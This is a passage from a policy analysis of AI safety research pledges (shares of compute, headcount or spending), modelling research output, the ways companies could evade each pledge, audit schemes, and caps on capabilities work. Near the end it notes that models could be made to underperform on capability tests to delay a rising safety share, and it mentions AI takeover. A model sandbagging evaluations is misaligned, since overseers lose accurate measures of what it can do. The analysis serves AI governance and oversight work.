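| 20% of spending, no hiring | about 221 | 40 | $148 million | 1.8 |

Taken separately, the compute and headcount pledges add about the same output per dollar. Keeping the original team would cost about $50 million a year at the new prices. The compute pledge costs another $78 million and adds 0.8 to output, while the headcount pledge costs another $20 million and adds 0.2, so each adds about 0.1 for every $10 million. But hiring the same 20 researchers on top of the compute pledge adds nearly 0.8, compared with 0.2 without the extra chips.

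Pledging a fifth of spending costs the same as pledging a fifth of compute and a fifth of the researchers, but it lets the company choose the mix. The best mix here has 80 fewer units of compute and 39 more people, which raises output by 29 percent.

That advantage disappears if the company can't hire. It then has to put all the extra money into chips, and spending $20 million more than under the plain compute pledge adds only 0.03 to output. Higher pay, which Goolsbee found after increases in government research spending, reduces the advantage less. If the cost of a safety researcher rose to $1.5 million, the same $148 million would pay for about 70 researchers and 87 units of compute, and output would be 2.5.

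### Which results survive other assumptions

The example assumes that new researchers are as good as the old ones from their first day and never duplicate each other's work. It also gives the safety team a low σ of 0.5, although the company as a whole behaves as if compute easily replaces researchers. The company's compute per researcher rose sixfold while the price of compute halved relative to pay, which is about the increase implied by Whitfill and Wu's σ estimate of 2.58. Safety research may differ from the company's other research, or σ may be higher than 0.5 for both.

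Developers also could not all triple their compute each year for long. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. In the last row, the team depends on near-frontier experiments, and each one needs nine times as much compute as two years earlier.

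| | 20% of compute | 20% of researchers | 20% of both | 20% of spending, free hiring | 20% of spending, no hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| σ = 2 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| σ = 0.5, near-frontier experiments | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A headcount pledge without extra compute never does best. It does very badly for a team that needs near-frontier experiments, because 60 people would be sharing a ninth as many experiments as 40 people had before. It does poorly in other cases partly because the company hired slowly. If the number of researchers had quadrupled to 800, the headcount pledge would have given an output of 1.6 at σ = 0.5, not far below that of the compute pledge.

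If the company can hire freely, pledging a fifth of spending is never worse than pledging a fifth of both compute and headcount, since the company could always choose that mix. Compared with the plain compute pledge, the spending pledge produces 84 percent more research at σ = 0.5 but only 18 percent more at σ = 2, where the company would do best to cut its safety staff to 29 and buy more chips. If hiring is impossible, a fifth of spending does worse than a fifth of both at σ = 1 or below. So the case for a spending pledge depends as much on the labour market as on σ.

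### How a company could evade each unit

The easiest way to evade a compute pledge is to count monitoring or borderline training runs as safety research. Suppose the company fills 45 of its 180 pledged units with monitoring that it needed anyway. With 40 researchers and σ = 0.5, research output falls only from 1.80 to 1.74, because the missing chips were adding very little. At σ = 2, output falls by a fifth. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much harm relabelling does without some idea of how well the team could have used the chips.

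A company can also choose which chips to give its safety team. If the pledge counts chips rather than computing power, the company can meet it with old ones. OpenAI's safety team reportedly got the oldest hardware.

Evading a headcount pledge does more damage when people are scarce. If the company has promised a fifth of both inputs but gives 20 capabilities researchers new titles without changing their work, output is 1.8 instead of 2.6. If it hires 20 people who are half as productive as the existing staff, output is 2.2. Hiring weaker candidates is hard to prove and may not be deliberate, since a manager with 20 posts to fill by December will lower their standards.

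Under a spending pledge, the amount of compute the safety team gets depends on the price the company charges it. A company that paid $0.49 million for a unit of compute might argue that the fair price is the market rental price. If that is $0.98 million, the 40 researchers get about 110 units instead of 221, and research output falls from 1.8 to 1.7. The company has met its pledge on paper and kept $54 million worth of compute. Neither price is obviously wrong, so a spending pledge needs to specify the pricing rule in advance. Bonuses for existing safety staff would also count as safety spending without adding any research.

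A company can also weaken any of the three pledges by changing the total from which the share is calculated. It can reduce its number of researchers by using contractors, or its compute by having another firm run experiments for it.

### What outsiders can check

Compute has the most developed plan for outside checks. Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used and, depending on the kind of work, the model, code and data involved. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks the company would publish the totals, the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects drawn at random in proportion to their compute. An independent auditor would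 check the result.

The random sample could be quite effective against crude relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged to projects that plainly didn't fit, a sample of 30 would include at least one 96 percent of the time. If the share were a twentieth, the chance would be 79 percent. Someone would still have to recognise such a project from the company's own description of it.

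Idle compute is a separate category covering chips that are switched off, kept as spares or not yet installed. It makes up 7 percent of the total in Dean and Larsen's illustration. Under this system, a company that reserved chips for safety and left them off could not report them as safety research. But chips that repeat pointless runs all day would pass as research, so the disclosure reveals surplus compute only when the company leaves it idle.

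Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would hardly matter when checking a pledge of 20 percent, but it is larger than the 4 percent that non-capabilities research receives in their illustration. They recommend publishing the figures where false statements have consequences. A company could start with the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move the figures to its financial disclosures.

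Auditors also have to look for chips missing from the records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes checking that the visible compute does what the company claims from checking that there is no hidden compute. Under a percentage pledge, hidden compute reduces the total used to calculate the safety team's share. A company that pledged 20% and reported only 800 of its 900 units would owe its safety team 160 units instead of 180.

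The boundary between capabilities and other work is the hardest part to audit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that works even when companies reframe their projects to get around it. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these aims, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use compute for safety and for customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that does advance capabilities.

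That preference makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, but in a safety pledge, a strict definition could create the surplus that critics of fixed shares worry about. Training a large model with and without a new safety method might also teach the company how to train better models, so a strict auditor would not count it toward the pledge. To fill its quota, the company would turn to work that clearly has no such effect, such as tracing how small models work, which is where a surplus appears first.

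Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to slow capabilities. But a safety researcher who needs only one chip might make an important discovery, and that work would barely show up in a compute disclosure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training advanced models, so safety research's share of compute doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort.

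According to the same report, Anthropic's figure of 6 percent excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also excludes compute for safety classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of its models. Anthropic calls the figure conservative, but a company with a quota to meet would have a strong incentive to count both exclusions.

Nobody has published an equally detailed scheme for staff or spending. Outsiders can see some job advertisements and the names on research papers, but not how employees divide their time. Accountants already check a company's total spending, but they have no standard for which costs count as safety. The forum post *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation* proposes that companies disclose their compute spending daily. It acknowledges that companies might disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products,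 and relies on heavy penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud.

People working inside the company could check more. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with such evaluators. They could ask safety researchers whether they are short of chips, colleagues or neither, and compare the answers with the logs. This would test any pledge better than a percentage would, although outsiders would have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

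### A third of the research budget

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors asked AI companies to devote at least a third of their R&D budgets to safety. Because this is a share of spending, a company could use it to hire people, buy chips, or pay outside groups. In the running example, a third of the budget is $247 million. If the company can hire freely and σ = 0.5, the best number of safety researchers is about 165, which gives an output of 5.5.

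If the company could not hire at all, output would be 1.9. Raising the pledge from a fifth of the budget to a third would then cost almost $100 million a year and increase safety research by 4 percent. To avoid this, the company would have to grow its safety team from 40 to 165 in two years, doubling it each year. The leading developers have grown that fast overall, but more than half of this company's 300 researchers would then work on safety. Many would have to come from its own capabilities teams, which some supporters of the proposal would consider an advantage.

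### A minimum share for safety

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and at least 70 percent for serving customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of that compute for capabilities, and would rise once the rules seemed to work.

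It addresses relabelling by requiring a company to publish the results and code of everything it runs on its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that did capabilities research there would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would need to check only whether the work is public, which is far easier than judging its purpose.

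The AI Futures Project acknowledges that under the publication rule, companies may not want to run safety experiments with the code behind their real products if the details could leak, and that experiments on substitutes may be less relevant. Publication removes the motive to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but a company could still fill its quota with pointless repeat experiments.

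The amount of research a 25 percent minimum would produce depends on staffing. By the earlier estimate, safety research takes about 3.6 percent of Anthropic's total compute, so the minimum would give its safety researchers roughly seven times as many chips. If they now have a sensible balance of staff and chips, σ is 0.5 and nobody joins them, their output would rise by 75 percent, and the last chip would add a sixteenth as much as an extra chip does today. The AI Futures Project offers one way around the staffing limit by also counting compute that a company donates to outside safety non-profits.

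A minimum share for safety doesn't by itself determine whether the compute comes from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares the two. Taking compute from customers, as in the simulations described earlier, delays no new capability. Taking it from capabilities research delays each capability, which gives researchers more time to prepare, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends on how much customers gain when the company reaches the end of the period. If they gain a lot, they also lose a lot from delay, so it is better to take the compute from them. In Gan's main scenario, taking it only from customers, mostly early on, brings the risk within one percentage point of the lowest found under any rule that also cuts capabilities research.

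### A share that rises with capability

A fixed percentage does not change with how dangerous the models are. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes that companies promise to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The share would keep rising as models improved beyond that score.

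Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 31 points below the trigger. ptd notes that five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models can complete. At the past rate of one doubling every four to seven months, 31 points would take two to three and a half years, or less if progress has sped up. Until then, a company could keep such a promise by doing nothing. ptd admits that 25 percent would be far too little by that point, but defends the proposal as something that companies might accept now and build on later.

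The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. We can't infer from this comparison how much safety research an AI company could do with a quarter of its chips. Also, a reactor's safety systems are part of the plant, so they resemble monitoring more than research.

If AI systems become good at safety research as they improve, tying the share to capability would raise it around the time the safety team can use more compute. The timing would also no longer depend on a quarterly budget meeting. But a company could delay the increase by making its models underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project raises this problem about capability measurements in general, and thinks auditors could probably detect the underperformance.

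### Compute for researchers elsewhere

In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia offered British AI safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, or about $50 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Imperial College and groups led by Oxford University and University College London will study the safety of AI agents, the security of models that anyone can download, and defences against real-world threats.

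The pledge is stated in dollars, but the researchers will get computing capacity, which they can't spend on salaries. How much capacity they get depends on the price. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million would keep about 2,850 chips running all year, and at $4 half as many. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but EconoTimes reports that the companies and their terms are not settled. If the price stays fixed for five years while market prices fall, the pledge will be worth much less than its stated value.

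The amount doesn't depend on the size of Nvidia's business, so it won't grow beyond what the researchers can use. It also goes to universities, which already employ the staff and may have a much worse shortage of chips than a developer's safety team. A dollar of compute could easily produce more research there. But universities can't use it to study a company's newest unreleased models unless the company gives them access.

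### Why a cap doesn't need safety staff

A government or a group of companies could set a maximum for capabilities research instead of a minimum for safety. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up more lasting rules.

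In their illustration of a somewhat looser cap, capabilities research falls to 20 percent of compute, which frees 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 to research that doesn't advance capabilities. If safety researchers couldn't use their 7 points, the company could sell that compute to customers too, or switch the chips off, and capabilities progress would slow just as much.

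A cap therefore works even if the marginal product of safety compute is zero, because it reduces the research the company does and so gives safety researchers more time, whether or not they get more chips. A safety minimum is useful only to the extent that somebody can turn the compute into findings, unless the minimum is so high that it acts as a cap, a point the AI Futures Project makes about its own proposal. A strict definition of capabilities work also causes fewer problems under a cap, because misclassifying a few harmless projects only tightens the cap slightly.

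A cap does not in itself add any safety research. If the company doesn't enlarge its safety team during the extra year, the gain is a year's work by the existing team and whatever others do in that time. The AI Futures Project adds that a constant cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, although a slowdown would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with the research. A cap also has to cover both experiments and final training runs. Lifland warns that if companies only postpone training runs, improved methods will accumulate and may cause a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumes.

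### Combining terms

The most obvious way to fix a compute pledge is to add a minimum for staff. In the running example, pledging a fifth of both compute and researchers gives an output of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for a fifth of compute alone. The two percentages needn't be equal. With 10 percent of the compute and 30 percent of the researchers, the company would have 90 units of compute and 90 people on safety. Output would be 3.0, and the cost would be $134 million, which is less than pledging a fifth of both would cost.

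The result depends on σ, though. At σ = 2, 10 and 30 percent would produce 3.3, well below the 4.5 from a fifth of both. If the team needs near-frontier experiments, that split would produce 0.8 instead of 1.2. Someone who is unsure about σ might prefer equal percentages, which are never the best choice in the table but avoid the worst results. The staffing minimum should also allow a year or two for hiring, or the company will fill posts with whoever is available.

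Carry-over reduces the waste from expiring budgets, but the amount a team gets back depends on how its loan is measured. Suppose that in the middle year of the example, when the company has 300 units of compute at $0.70 million each, the safety team lends 15 of its 60 units to other teams. A year later, the company owes it 15 units if the loan is measured in compute, 21 if in dollars, and 45 if as a share of the fleet. Only the share would keep up with the growth of near-frontier experiments, but it would be a threefold return for a team that works on small models. A time limit of perhaps a year would stop the company from running up a large debt and then dissolving the team it owes.

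Giving outside researchers access to compute brings in labour that the company can't hire. Suppose the company has 180 units for 40 safety researchers and gives half to 40 equally good researchers at universities, who previously had only 1.25 units. Output inside the company falls from 1.8 to 1.6, while output at the universities rises from 0.1 to 1.6. Total output rises by about 70 percent with no extra spending. In practice, the company would also have to help the visitors use its systems and, for work on unreleased models, trust them with its secrets. The gain is smaller if the universities have plenty of chips, or if the company later hires their best people.

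A company could also replace the quota with a right of first call. The safety team would own no chips but could claim up to, say, 20 percent of the fleet whenever it had an experiment ready, and the company would have to provide them within a fixed time. Other teams would use the chips until then, as they do under Runway's lending system. Large training runs would need an exception or a longer notice period, since taking away a fifth of the chips partway through one could be very expensive.

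If a safety team doesn't use its right to claim compute, outsiders can't tell from usage alone whether it doesn't need the compute or is afraid to ask. OpenAI's team could also request extra compute, but managers repeatedly refused. An outside auditor would need a record of each request, how long the team waited, and the reason for any refusal. This record would also help show how much a lack of chips holds back safety research. If the team regularly claimed the full 20 percent and had good projects waiting, the limit would be too low. If it rarely claimed more than 5 percent, the company would do better to spend the money on hiring.

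### The case for a plain share of compute

These refinements make a pledge longer and give the company more terms to argue about. A plain share of compute is one number and a definition. An auditor with the logs can check it without knowing what anyone earns, which researchers count as safety staff, or what a chip should cost. It is also easy to remember, which is presumably why people still bring up OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

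A compute pledge also has a cost that outsiders can see. In the example, the pledged chips cost $88 million a year, and the company could have used them to train better models or serve customers. Renaming a department costs almost nothing. A company that keeps handing over the chips shows that it will accept a real loss, even if the safety team uses them poorly.

The best argument for pledging compute is that AI systems could do some of the research. The example so far has assumed that people do all of it. Suppose AI systems running on 20 units of compute could do the work of 40 safety researchers. Under the compute pledge, the team would use 80 of its 180 units to run them, and its output would rise from 1.8 to 5 with no new hires. Under the headcount pledge, output would stay at 1.2, because 60 people with 20 units have no compute to spare for AI systems.

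A company could wait for such systems before reassigning the chips, but that is when managers would be most reluctant to take any from capabilities research. A safety team would more easily keep a share it already held.
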